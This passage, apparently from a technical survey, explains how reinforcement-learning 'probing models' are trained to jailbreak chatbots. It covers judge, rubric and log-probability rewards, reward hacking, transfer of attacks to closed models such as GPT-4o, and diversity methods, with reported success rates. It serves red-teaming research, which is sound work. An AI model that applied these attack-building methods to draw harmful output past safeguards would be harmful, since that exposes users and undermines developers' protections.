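On validation sentences, the classifiers were on average more than 99% accurate on nontoxic text but only 76% accurate on toxic text. Because toxic text was so rare, a large share of the rewards early in training could be mistakes, even with an error rate below 1% on nontoxic text. For example, if 1% of replies are toxic and the classifiers wrongly flag 0.5% of the others, then in 1,000 replies they would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about five.

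Training raised the share of toxic completions from under 1% to an average of 31% over two runs. The labels used to train the new classifier came from an existing toxicity classifier, which the researchers used as a stand-in for human labelers and also to measure the final success rate. The result therefore does not show that building a classifier from scratch works better than using an existing one.

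Their second experiment is a better test, though it concerned false statements. They sampled 20,000 statements from a version of GPT-3 and had people label each as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Classifiers trained on these labels marked 30% of the original statements as false, and 74% of the completions after reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on an existing dataset of true and false claims. With these classifiers, the share marked as false rose from 61% to 95%, but the completions showed no apparent tendency to be false. Many were violent or abusive text that made no clear claim.

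The existing dataset had no "neither" label, so classifiers trained on it had to label every text true or false, even when it was neither. The researchers added that label only after reading what the target produced, which is the best argument for their approach. The evidence that the custom classifiers worked is weaker, because the 74% figure comes from the classifiers' own labels and the claim that the completions resembled political misinformation is based on reading examples.

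The bank's researchers built a newer classifier of this kind by training a small model, with 421 million parameters, on 48,538 exchanges that the language model Opus had judged. Its agreement with Opus on held-out exchanges rose from 52.7% to 92.3%, and it took a median of 27 milliseconds to judge an exchange. But a classifier trained to imitate a judge will tend to learn that judge's mistakes too, including giving credit for the wrong goal. Liu, Kemik and colleagues have not yet tested the classifier as a reward during training.

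### A question for each goal

When no classifier exists for a goal, a language model can judge whether the reply meets it. In a rule-based reward, the trainer writes a yes-or-no question about the reply, asks a language model to answer it, and uses the probability of "yes" as the reward. For example, the question might be whether the reply explains in detail how to embezzle money. This question is the "rule", so the trainer only has to reword the question to change the goal.

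Beutel and colleagues had a language model write the questions from an existing collection of requests that people had used to test a chatbot. They told it to be specific, asking about the particular crime rather than about crime in general. For unsafe replies, they averaged the answer with a score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier:

R = 0.5 × P(yes) + 0.5 × moderation score.

Averaging the two parts lets one compensate for the other. A reply that the moderation classifier scores at 1 earns 0.5 even if it has nothing to do with the goal, and the probing models often ended up optimizing for the moderation score and largely ignoring the question. Multiplying the two parts would give that reply zero, but the reward would also stay near zero until both parts improved, which makes early successes harder to find.

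### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgment into several written criteria. It may be a checklist of yes-or-no questions or a set of scales. Bullwinkel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each reply from 0 to 10 on how well it matched the objective (a), how harmful it was (c) and how detailed it was (d). The reward was

a × (c + d) / 200.

A reply rated 8 for relevance, with 6 and 4 on the scales for detail and harm, earns 8 × (6 + 4) / 200 = 0.40. An irrelevant reply earns zero, however harmful it is, but a harmless reply can still earn 0.50 if it gets top marks for relevance and detail. The formula therefore does more to discourage irrelevant replies than long, harmless ones.

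Many rubrics measure how much the target helps somebody with bad intentions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a well-known one, StrongREJECT, which runs from 1 for no useful help to 5 for the most help possible. It suits requests for dangerous information but not the narrower kind of toxicity. A chatbot that insults somebody who asked for a recipe should score 1, because it has given no help.

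Language models can write the rubrics too, which saves labor but adds another source of error. *RubricArmor* (2026) treats such rubrics as vulnerable to reward hacking. To fix them, it searches for replies that satisfy the rubric without properly doing the task, revises the rubric, and searches again.

### Generated rubrics at NVIDIA

Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well a probing model could do with generated rubrics and no ready-made classifier. They took 15 training goals from garak, the open-source testing tool that also supplied their detectors. Most of the goals involved toxicity in the ordinary sense, including insults, threats, slurs and bullying.

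For each goal, a large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions. A "yes" meant that the target had done what the goal described. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training instructions. The probing model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, wrote a prompt for each instruction, and a judge used the five questions to decide whether the target's reply was a success. The researchers trained it with GRPO, and the reward took one of three values:

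- −0.2 if the output was so badly formatted that no prompt could be extracted.
- 0 if the prompt failed.
- 1 if it succeeded.

The penalty for malformed outputs gives the probing model something to learn even when every attack fails. In a group of five with one malformed output and four failed prompts, the malformed output gets an advantage of −2 and each of the others gets +0.5. The model learns only formatting from this group, because the four failed prompts all get the same advantage.

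In preliminary experiments with one goal at a time, the researchers found no substantial difference between rewards of −0.2, 0 and 1 and rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. This is expected because GRPO subtracts the group mean, so adding 0.2 to every reward has no effect, and −0.2, 0 and 1 are equivalent to 0, 0.2 and 1.2. The two schemes therefore differ only in how much they reward success relative to correct formatting.

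In the main experiment, the version that did best on validation had trained against Gemma 3 12B. Its success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the training goals, with Qwen3-235B as the judge, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on unseen goals. The best version trained against Qwen3-8B reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, an improvement about twice as large.

Validation used only the training goals, and the version it selected was not the best on new goals. On some unseen goals, success peaked before the three passes over the training data ended, which suggests that the probing model was specializing in the training goals. The unseen goals were also mostly about code, such as malware and imports of packages that do not exist. The results on them show that some skill carried over to quite different tasks, but not how well the probing model would find an unfamiliar kind of abuse.

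The detectors also add uncertainty. The malware detector checks only for code, so it can count a harmless script as a success, and it missed code in some languages. On some unseen goals, every model scored zero because the generated instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for. All results come from single runs. The researchers found little reward exploitation in the main experiment, unlike in their preliminary ones.

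### The target as its own judge

Padmakumar and colleagues tried two judges during training: Qwen3-8B for every target, and the target itself. They report that the target was generally the more effective judge, but they give no figures for this comparison and do not test why.

The comparison also covers only two of the three targets, because the third was Qwen3-8B, for which the two options are the same model. The other two, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B, are both larger than Qwen3-8B. The target may have been the better judge simply because it was the more capable model, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

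A model may also be better at interpreting its own replies, for instance at telling a hedged refusal from reluctant compliance, but it might be biased towards them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias on tasks where a program could check each criterion. On coding tasks, GPT-5 as a judge passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. For Gemma 3 12B, the judge in NVIDIA's best run, the ratio was 0.97 on coding and 1.03 on following instructions, which is almost no bias.

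A judge biased toward its own replies would not clearly help here. In NVIDIA's rubrics, a "yes" means the target misbehaved, so such a judge might answer "no" too often and deny the probing model rewards it had earned. Pombal and colleagues found that on medical questions, criteria that count against a reply were especially prone to this bias. Judge capability therefore seems the most likely explanation, but a proper test would need two judges of similar ability, each grading its own replies and the other's.

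The main risk is that the target and the judge share blind spots. If the same model fills both roles and does not recognize a word as a slur, it may use the word in a reply and then judge that reply harmless. Suppose two kinds of prompt draw abuse equally often, but the judge recognizes 90% of the abuse drawn by the first kind and 10% of the abuse drawn by the second. The first kind earns nine times the reward, so training will mostly abandon the second, even if people would consider the abuse it draws worse. A separate judge has gaps too, but they are less likely to match the target's.

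Measuring success with a different judge catches only some of these errors. NVIDIA's 85% is based on Qwen3-235B's judgments, so it can't result from Gemma scoring its own replies too leniently or too harshly, although both judges used the same generated questions. The separate classifier that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for evaluation provides a similar check, since GPT-4.1 was both target and judge during their training. These checks can expose rewards for harmless replies, but not the failures that the probing model stopped searching for, because the prompts that would cause them are no longer in the sample. Neither study tested for these missed failures. Doing so would require prompts from another source and people to label the replies.

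Using several judges from different model families should make a shared blind spot less likely. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Training a probing model this way would require five judgments of every reply.

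## Rewards from the target's own probabilities

A judge can only score a reply that the target has already written. If the target exposes its token probabilities, the tester needs neither a reply nor a judge. The tester picks a toxic answer in advance and rewards prompts that make the target more likely to give it.

### Scoring an answer chosen in advance

To score an existing answer, the tester feeds the target a prompt followed by the answer and reads the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the target would write exactly that answer. In practice, trainers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

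Du and colleagues built Atoxia on this idea. Their probing model, Mistral 7B, receives a toxic answer y* and writes a question x and an answer opening o, which suggests how a reply might begin. The reward is

R(x, o) = log p(y* | x, o) = Σ log p(y*_t | x, o, y*_<t),

where p is the target's probability, y*_t is the answer's token number t, and y*_<t stands for the tokens before it. With the KL penalty added, training maximizes

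J(θ) = E[log p(y* | x, o) − β log (π_θ(x, o | y*) / π_ref(x, o | y*))].

The average runs over the toxic answers in the training set and over the questions and openings that the probing model writes for them. The first term favors prompts that make the chosen answer likely, and the second is the usual KL penalty.

Two prompts almost never get the same score, so the model being trained can learn even from a batch in which the target would refuse every prompt.

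Du and colleagues set β to 0.07 for one target and 0.05 for the rest. By the earlier formula for the ideal probing model, a prompt's probability should end up proportional to

π_ref(x, o | y*) × p(y* | x, o)^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. If π_ref describes how common each prompt is, the formula gives the probability that each one preceded the answer. With β = 0.05, the exponent is 20, so a prompt that doubles the answer's probability has its weight multiplied by 2²⁰, or about a million. The penalty is therefore weak in theory, but the training was so short (one pass over a few hundred answers) that the probing model probably never came close to the distribution the formula gives.

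### What the reward measures

Suppose the target gives a 100-token answer an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, for a total of −100. A better prompt raises the average to −0.8 and the total to −80. The reward rises by 20, making the answer about 485 million times more likely. Yet the chance of the target writing that exact text is still only e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 in 10³⁵, so in practice it will never appear.

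The reward therefore shows which of two prompts makes the target more likely to give a particular answer, but it is a poor measure of how often users would see toxic replies. It also gives no credit for replies that express the same abuse in different words.

It can even point the wrong way. Suppose the target gives a toxic reply only if it starts with "Sure", and compare two prompts:

- After the first prompt, "Sure" has a probability of 10%, and the answer's other 99 tokens average −1.0. The reward is −2.3 − 99 = −101.3.
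- After the second prompt, "Sure" has a probability of 0.1%, and the other tokens average −0.8. The reward is −6.9 − 79.2 = −86.1.

The second prompt gets a reward 15 points higher, although the target complies with it a hundred times less often. Whether the target refuses depends mostly on its first few tokens, but all 100 tokens count towards the reward, and the tester's method scores the later ones as if the target had already complied.

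Short answers reduce this problem. AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests that Du and colleagues used, pairs each request with a one-line answer that agrees to the request and restates it. But a target can agree and then deliver nothing harmful. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward on AdvBench and added a judge to check that the replies were harmful. The judge's instructions include a graded example of a reply that promises bomb-making instructions and then describes baking a cake.

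### Answers of different length

Each extra token adds another negative log-probability to the reward, so a low reward may mean only that the answer is long. A 10-token answer averaging −1.0 per token gets −10, while a 100-token answer averaging −0.8 gets −80, even though the target assigns the longer answer a higher average log-probability per token.

Comparing prompts for the same answer is fair because the answer's length is constant. But when training mixes answers of different lengths, the long ones can dominate the updates unless the trainer rescales the rewards. A prompt that raises every token's log-probability by 0.2 gains 2 points on a 10-token answer and 20 on a 100-token one. A fixed β also has less effect relative to the larger differences in reward.

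Dividing by length gives the average per token, which removes the most obvious distortion, but long and short answers are still not fully comparable. A long answer's later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict. Du and colleagues use the total in their formula and do not test the effect of length.

### Results against open models

For evaluation, Du and colleagues had the target write real replies and counted successes in two ways. Keyword matching checks the reply against a fixed list of phrases to catch plain refusals such as "I cannot". The other method asks GPT-4o whether the reply contains anything harmful. On AdvBench's test set, keyword matching gave first-try success rates of 73.1% for Mistral 7B, 82.7% for Vicuna 7B and 18.3% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

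GPT-4o's verdicts give lower success rates, especially for Vicuna, where the rate drops to 22.1%. GPT-4o is also the only judge for which Du and colleagues report the probing model's results both before and after training. Their second dataset, HH-Harmless, consists of harmful replies filtered from a collection of chatbot conversations. Each cell gives the success rate before and after training, in percent.

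| Target | AdvBench, one try | AdvBench, ten tries | HH-Harmless, one try | HH-Harmless, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.3 → 62.5 | 87.5 → 98.1 | 42.2 → 28.6 | 81.6 → 73.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.2 → 22.1 | 75.0 → 84.6 | 32.0 → 37.4 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.6 → 12.5 | 42.3 → 48.1 | 7.5 → 15.0 | 47.6 → 54.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.5 → 20.2 | 69.2 → 68.3 | 17.0 → 41.5 | 70.1 → 90.5 |

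Training raised the first-try rate in seven of the eight cases, but often not by much. AdvBench's test set has 104 answers, so the gains against Vicuna and Llama 2 amount to two extra successes each. On HH-Harmless, training more than doubled the rate against Llama 3 but clearly lowered it against Mistral. Much of Atoxia's success thus comes from asking a model, before any reinforcement learning, to write a question and an opening for a known answer.

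### Transfer to closed models

A tester who can't see a model's probabilities can train against an open model and send the resulting prompts to the closed one. Du and colleagues did this with three OpenAI models, using AdvBench's test set:

| Closed model | Trained against | One try, keywords | One try, GPT-4o judge | Ten tries, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B | 83.7% | 52.9% | 91.4% |
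| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 2 7B | 39.4% | 13.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 15.4% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 2 7B | 41.4% | 25.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 38.5% | 13.5% | 54.8% |

Against GPT-4o mini, the probing model trained on Llama 2 succeeds 39.4% of the time when success is measured by keywords and 13.5% when GPT-4o is the judge. The difference comes entirely from how success is counted. The keyword method counts any reply that contains none of the listed refusal phrases, which can include a harmless reply that steers the user towards legal behavior. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, and Du and colleagues show one harmless reply that it judged harmful and one harmful reply that it judged harmless.

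The prompts trained against Llama 2 worked twice as often on GPT-4o (25.0%) as on Llama 2 itself (12.5%), according to the judge. This makes it unlikely that training found weaknesses peculiar to Llama 2. The prompts may just be good at getting chatbots to elaborate. Du and colleagues did not send the untrained model's prompts to the closed models, so the transfer results don't show that training helped. The trained prompts beat AdvPrompter, an earlier method that scored 3.8% on GPT-4o by the same judge, but AdvPrompter works differently, adding a suffix to the request and supplying no opening. All these targets are several generations old.

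### How much of the work the opening does

The answer opening is included because chatbots readily refuse a harmful question on its own. Du and colleagues report that optimizing the question alone had little effect on the target, but they give only two pairs of examples and no figures.

In one pair of prompts, Llama 3 8B refuses to answer the version that asks about literature that denies people their rights. The other version's opening already contains a prejudiced claim about a group. Llama 3 calls the opening a great start, repeats the claim as something the user had mentioned, and adds similar claims. The judge reads only the reply, so it can attribute entirely to the target a claim that the probing model supplied.

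The examples don't isolate the effect of the opening either, because the questions also differ. A proper test would compare replies to the same question with and without the opening. It would also pair the opening with a harmless question, and count only the toxic material the target added. Du and colleagues ran no such test. Agreeing with a prejudiced user and volunteering the prejudice are both failures, but Atoxia's success rates don't distinguish between them.

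### Prompts that repeat the answer

The probing model is given the toxic answer before it writes the prompt. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, so copying part of the answer into the question or the opening can raise the answer's probability. The reward does nothing to discourage this. The instruction to the probing model asks for a preliminary answer rather than a complete one, but training can make the model follow that instruction less closely if doing so increases the reward.

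Du and colleagues do not measure how much their prompts overlap with the answers. They report that the prompts are fluent, with a perplexity of 4.53 for Vicuna and 5.80 for Llama 2. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower number means more predictable text.) However, they computed perplexity for the prompt given the toxic answer, so words copied from the answer would be easy to predict and would also lower it.

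Li and colleagues saw the problem when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which takes two prompts for the same text and makes the one with the higher reward more likely. Some of the probing models learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the text.

In their test with 574 harmful sentences, a prompt succeeded if the target reproduced the sentence exactly. For each sentence, they sampled 25 prompts and used the one that made the sentence most probable. The success rate rose from 2.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 98.8% after preference training, but the published example prompts from the trained models contain the sentence itself. The 98.8% therefore seems to measure mostly how often the target will repeat a harmful sentence on request. Developers may want to know that, but it's a much weaker finding than evidence that a chatbot threatens people unprompted.

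The same training also produced more ordinary jailbreaks, which transferred unevenly. On 50 AdvBench requests, the success rate was 100% against the training target, 98% against the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suspected that their warm start had helped, because it used real user conversations that may have included attacks written by people. When they used machine-written conversations instead, the rate stayed at 100% on the training target but fell to zero on Claude.

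A filter can remove the crudest copying. *GPT-Red* (2026), which scores replies with rubrics rather than likelihoods, rejects any prompt that contains the disallowed content and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The same rule would suit Atoxia, though it would also reject some of Atoxia's openings.

### Scoring many answers instead of one

The propensity bound also uses the target's probabilities, but it doesn't rely on a single chosen answer. It samples replies from a weakened copy of the target, which misbehaves more readily, and corrects for how likely the real target would be to write them. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of the research organization Transluce calls it a lower bound that gives a smoother reward for rare behavior.

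A standard result, Jensen's inequality, gives a bound of this kind. Let S(y) be a judge's score for reply y, above 0 and at most 1, and let q be the weakened copy's probabilities. Then

log Σ p(y | x) S(y) ≥ Σ q(y | x) [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) + log S(y)].

The left side is the logarithm of the real target's average score, which the tester is meant to raise. The right side needs replies only from the copy. Suppose the copy writes a fully toxic reply and gives it a log-probability of −60, while the real target gives it −75. The reply then contributes −15. The exact wording is improbable under both models, so most of that improbability cancels, along with much of the distortion from length. However, the reward again depends on the judge, so the judge's mistakes affect it.

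Burzyński and colleagues compared this reward with their staged training. When they trained on eight goals at once, it outperformed both the staged method and direct training. On goals not used in training, the model trained with this reward succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemma 4 31B and 62.8% against gpt-oss-120b.

With a separate probing model for each hard goal, the same reward led to successes in only one of 12 combinations of goal and target. The probing model's refusals to write attacks were only part of the cause. On one goal, the researchers started from a version that no longer refused, and only one run in three succeeded. A smoother reward evidently doesn't guarantee that training will find successful attacks. The bound can also rise while the real success rate stays the same, for instance if a prompt only makes the two models' wording more similar.

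### Prompts that could arise in ordinary use

The target's probabilities can also score the prompt. A developer may care more about a plausible remark that sets off abuse than about a bizarre one that no user would type. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, built this into the reward:

R = α U(y) + ζ U(x, y) + γ log p(x | c) / length(x).

In this formula, c is the conversation so far, x is the probing model's prompt and y is the target's reply. U is the probability of unsafe content according to the guard model Llama Guard 3, first for the reply alone and then for the prompt and reply together. The last term is the prompt's average log-probability per token under the target. With γ = 0.25, the value in the main test, a prompt averaging −3 per token gets 0.5 more reward than one averaging −5. If α is 1, that is half the difference in reward between a reply with U = 0 and one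 with U = 1.

The target was Llama 3.1 8B without chat training, so it continued the text. Each test began with a harmless Reddit conversation and ran for three turns. In the results, a higher log perplexity means a less likely prompt.

| Source of the prompts | Unsafe replies | Log perplexity of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on toxicity prompts | 7.4% | 3.53 |
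| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Prompts written by people to provoke chatbots | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

Hardy and colleagues' method did better than every alternative at eliciting unsafe replies, but two of the alternatives wrote likelier prompts. Hardy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method is best on both measures. They also conclude that it barely changes perplexity, but the gap of 0.6 from the untrained model is on a logarithmic scale, so the perplexity itself is about 80% higher.

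Lowering γ produced more unsafe replies and less likely prompts, but within each method, the likelier prompts tended to succeed more often. These findings are compatible because fluent prompts work well, even though rewarding toxicity alone still leads training towards strange ones. This is a good argument for including likelihood in the reward rather than filtering prompts afterwards, although the evidence comes from a single run, and Llama Guard 3 both supplied the reward and measured success.

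Likely prompts aren't always innocent. The trained models steered conversations towards politics, sex and profanity, which are common in internet text. The second term of the reward even increases when the probing model's own contribution makes the exchange unsafe.

The transfer tests add to this doubt. Hardy and colleagues trained a probing model from each of four models and tested each on all four targets. Against every target, the one built from Mistral 7B drew average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76, and the one built from Llama 3.1 8B drew scores between 0.20 and 0.24. The scores depended almost entirely on which model wrote the prompts. The researchers suspect that Mistral had fewer safeguards in its original training. If so, the scores reflect how inflammatory the probing model was more than how the targets differed.

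*GPT-Red* keeps prompts plausible by rejecting those that do not resemble a believable user conversation, rather than by using probabilities. This suits chatbots better, because the probability a model assigns to a text is only a rough guide to how often people write it.

### Other signals from inside a model

A tester with the same access could reward a low probability of refusal. The tester wouldn't have to choose an answer, but a polite change of subject would earn as much reward as an insult. Internal activations are another possible source of reward, though in *xJailbreak*, Lee, Ni and colleagues (2025) took the activations from a separate open model instead of the target and gave them a weight of only 0.2.

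When the target is itself a classifier, its confidence can serve as the reward. Liu, Kemik and colleagues did this with a detector of personal data, to test privacy rather than toxicity. The probing model must place a given piece of data, such as a phone number, in a text so that the detector misses it. The easiest way to earn the reward is to leave the number out or change a digit, so the researchers check that the original value is present before giving any reward. The check can't require an exact text match, because that would also reject a number disguised with unusual characters that a reader could still recover.

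## Why training narrows to a few prompts, and how to keep them varied

Maximizing the reward favors repetition, whether the reward comes from a judge or from the target's probabilities. Suppose a probing model can ask about pet peeves, noisy neighbors or bad films, and these questions earn average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The table shows how often it would ask each kind of question under three rules. The KL column uses the earlier formula for the ideal probing model, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that asks all three kinds equally often.

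| Questions about | Reward | Maximize reward only | Maximize with KL penalty | Sample in proportion to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet peeves | 0.9 | 100% | 73% | 45% |
| Noisy neighbors | 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 40% |
| Bad films | 0.3 | 0% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Average reward earned | | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

A pure maximizer asks only about pet peeves, because any other question lowers its average score. It drops questions about neighbors because they score 0.1 lower, a difference that could easily be an error by the judge. A developer who read 1,000 of its prompts would not learn that questions about neighbors also draw toxic replies. With the KL penalty, about two of the 1,000 questions would be about bad films, compared with 150 under proportional sampling. The bottom row shows how much that variety lowers the average score.

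Equal rewards don't prevent collapse either. If questions about neighbors also earned 0.9, every split between neighbors and pet peeves would have the same expected reward, so the reward wouldn't correct a chance drift towards one of them. Once the probing model rarely asks one kind of question, training has few chances to reinforce it, so the drift is hard to reverse. The KL penalty helps counter this drift.

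### How collapse looks in practice

Narrowing can be gradual and incomplete. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) followed three GRPO runs in which a prompt earned 1 for success and 0 for failure. The target was also in training, but Tava scored success against a frozen copy. At each checkpoint, the probing model wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful goals. Tava measured how far apart the eight were using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists.

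By the end of training, the average distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value, while the share of goals on which the first prompt succeeded had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, the prompts became more varied at first, with the average distance rising to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so an early check would have missed the later loss of variety.

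The late prompts used a narrower range of approaches, though few were near-copies of each other. According to automatic labels, 63% of the late successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, compared with none of the 20 successes before training.

Collapse can also be nearly total. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, plain reinforcement learning against a small Gemma chatbot produced a probing model that wrote essentially one prompt. That prompt worked 98% of the time on that chatbot but never on nine of ten other models. The 98% success rate therefore reflects a single weakness in the chatbot.

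### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues trace the narrowing to two gaps in the usual objective. Maximization pushes the probing model towards always writing the same prompt, and neither the toxicity reward nor the KL penalty gives any credit for a prompt it has not written before. Their method, curiosity-driven red teaming, adds three terms:

J = E[R(y) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ_E log π(x) + λ_W B_word(x) + λ_C B_emb(x)].

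- The entropy bonus, −log π(x), is larger for prompts that the probing model is currently unlikely to write, so it rewards randomness.
- The word-overlap term is B_word(x) = −Σ SelfBLEU(x, n), summed over several values of n. SelfBLEU(x, n) is roughly the share of the prompt's n-word sequences that already occur in earlier prompts.
- The embedding term is B_emb(x) = −Σ φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖), summed over all earlier prompts x′. Here φ(x) is the embedding of x, and the fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

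The λs are the weights. Hong and colleagues treat both novelty terms as being on the same 0-to-1 scale as the toxicity score, so the terms are in effect averages over earlier prompts. Each novelty term has a weight of 1.

The entropy bonus does little by itself, and the algebra suggests why. Together with the KL penalty, it makes the ideal probing model proportional to

π_ref(x)^(β/(β + λ_E)) × exp(R(x)/(β + λ_E)).

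The experiments used β = 0.001 and λ_E = 0.01, which makes the exponent on the reference model 1/11 and lets the probing model move away from it. But the formula also divides the reward by 0.011. If the reference model is equally likely to write two questions, one with a reward of 0.9 still gets almost 9,000 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.8. Adding only the entropy bonus raised embedding diversity slightly and left word overlap unchanged.

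The novelty terms differ because they change as training goes on. Suppose almost all the earlier prompts are the same question about pet peeves. Asking it again earns 0.9 for toxicity and about −1 from the embedding term, for a total of about −0.1. A new question with a toxicity of 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.2 earns 0.3. Once the probing model has repeated the new question often enough, it loses its advantage too.

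The probing model in all the experiments was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO. When the target was another GPT-2 that continued movie reviews, training with curiosity matched plain reinforcement learning on toxicity and produced far more varied prompts. Against two models that follow instructions, a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, it also beat plain reinforcement learning on toxicity. Hong and colleagues suggest that a broader search helped because effective prompts were harder to find on these targets.

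They also tried simpler remedies. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 increased variety, but not by nearly as much. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but reduced toxicity. Rewarding varied replies from the target, as Casper and colleagues had done, left the prompts repetitive, because the probing model could keep generating nearly the same prompt and get different replies.

These results cover every prompt written during training, up to 100,000 per run, not only those from the finished model. A probing model could repeat itself until the novelty reward ran out, then switch to different prompts, and still look varied over the whole run. The results are useful to a tester who keeps all the prompts, but they are weaker evidence of what the final model will write.

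The evidence that curiosity-driven training works against a well-defended target is weak. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, but the sample replies in the paper are mild. One politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. *Learning diverse attacks* tested curiosity-driven training on the same target with Llama Guard as the judge, and the training never found a prompt that met the researchers' standard. The two studies used different settings, but both results make sense if many of the 196 were classifier errors.

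### Separate goals and repeated attempts

A novelty reward pushes the probing model away from its earlier prompts but not toward any particular goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore first have a language model generate thousands of different goals, each with an example prompt and its own yes-or-no question (the rule-based reward from earlier). The example prompts are varied but rarely work, so reinforcement learning only has to make them effective.

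Training then goes through several attempts at each goal:

1. The probing model receives the goal and the example, and writes a prompt. Part of its reward depends on how closely the prompt's embedding matches the example's.
2. The trainer reports whether the prompt succeeded and asks for a different one.
3. The probing model writes another prompt with its earlier attempts in view. It now earns a diversity reward for differing from the most similar of those attempts.
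4. The cycle continues for five attempts in training and ten in testing.

Two prompts for the same goal will share a lot of content, and an ordinary similarity score would encourage the probing model to change the subject. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the goal from the embedding before comparing prompts. They collect the embeddings of all the examples in the batch, find the directions these span, and subtract the part of each prompt's embedding that lies along them:

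φ_style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)P,

where P is the matrix that projects onto the goal directions. The diversity reward is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new prompt's φ_style and that of any earlier attempt.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have three coordinates and the first represents the goal. Prompts at (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44) have a similarity of about 0.81. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 0.44, 0) and (0, 0, 0.44), which have a similarity of 0, so the probing model gets full credit for changing its approach.

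The complete reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length.

The example term applies only to the first attempt, and the diversity term only to later ones. The length term penalizes long prompts, because padding a prompt with arbitrary text is an easy way to make it look different.

Multiplying these terms has a different effect from averaging them. Compare two invented prompts, ignoring the other terms:

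| Prompt | Success | Diversity | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an approach that worked | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.095 |
| Tries a new approach | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

An average slightly favors the repeat, while the product favors the new approach by more than two to one. To stop the product from getting stuck near zero, Beutel and colleagues keep the length term between 0.5 and 1. To avoid rewarding useless novelty, *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) withholds diversity rewards until a prompt's success score passes a threshold.

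Beutel and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4 Turbo, using 654 goals kept out of training. A reply counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier scored it above 0.5. Diversity is based on cosine similarity, and higher numbers mean more variety. Style diversity is the same measure after removing the goal. The ranges show the variation across three training runs.

| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
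|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model shown one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

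Making several attempts per goal gave about seven times the diversity of plain training and lowered success by 0.10. That is a good trade, although the prompts were still much less varied than the untrained model's. With curiosity, success varied so widely (± 0.42) that the average means little. That range could come from two runs that almost always succeeded and one that mostly failed. Rewarding style raised style diversity, as intended, and success fell by an amount within the variation between runs.

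It's less clear how much the separate goals contributed, because the probing models often optimized the moderation score at the expense of the goals. When the researchers removed parts of the reward one at a time, they found that similarity to the example increased diversity more than the goal's own question did. Goals looked more useful in the prompt injection experiment, where the goal's question was the only measure of success. Training with one attempt per goal left diversity at 0.21, close to the untrained model's 0.23. Goals may therefore preserve variety well when the reward enforces them, but the experiment had no plain reinforcement learning run for comparison.

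### Sampling in proportion to a score

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace maximization with the proportional rule from the opening example. *Learning diverse attacks* trains a probing model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to a score,

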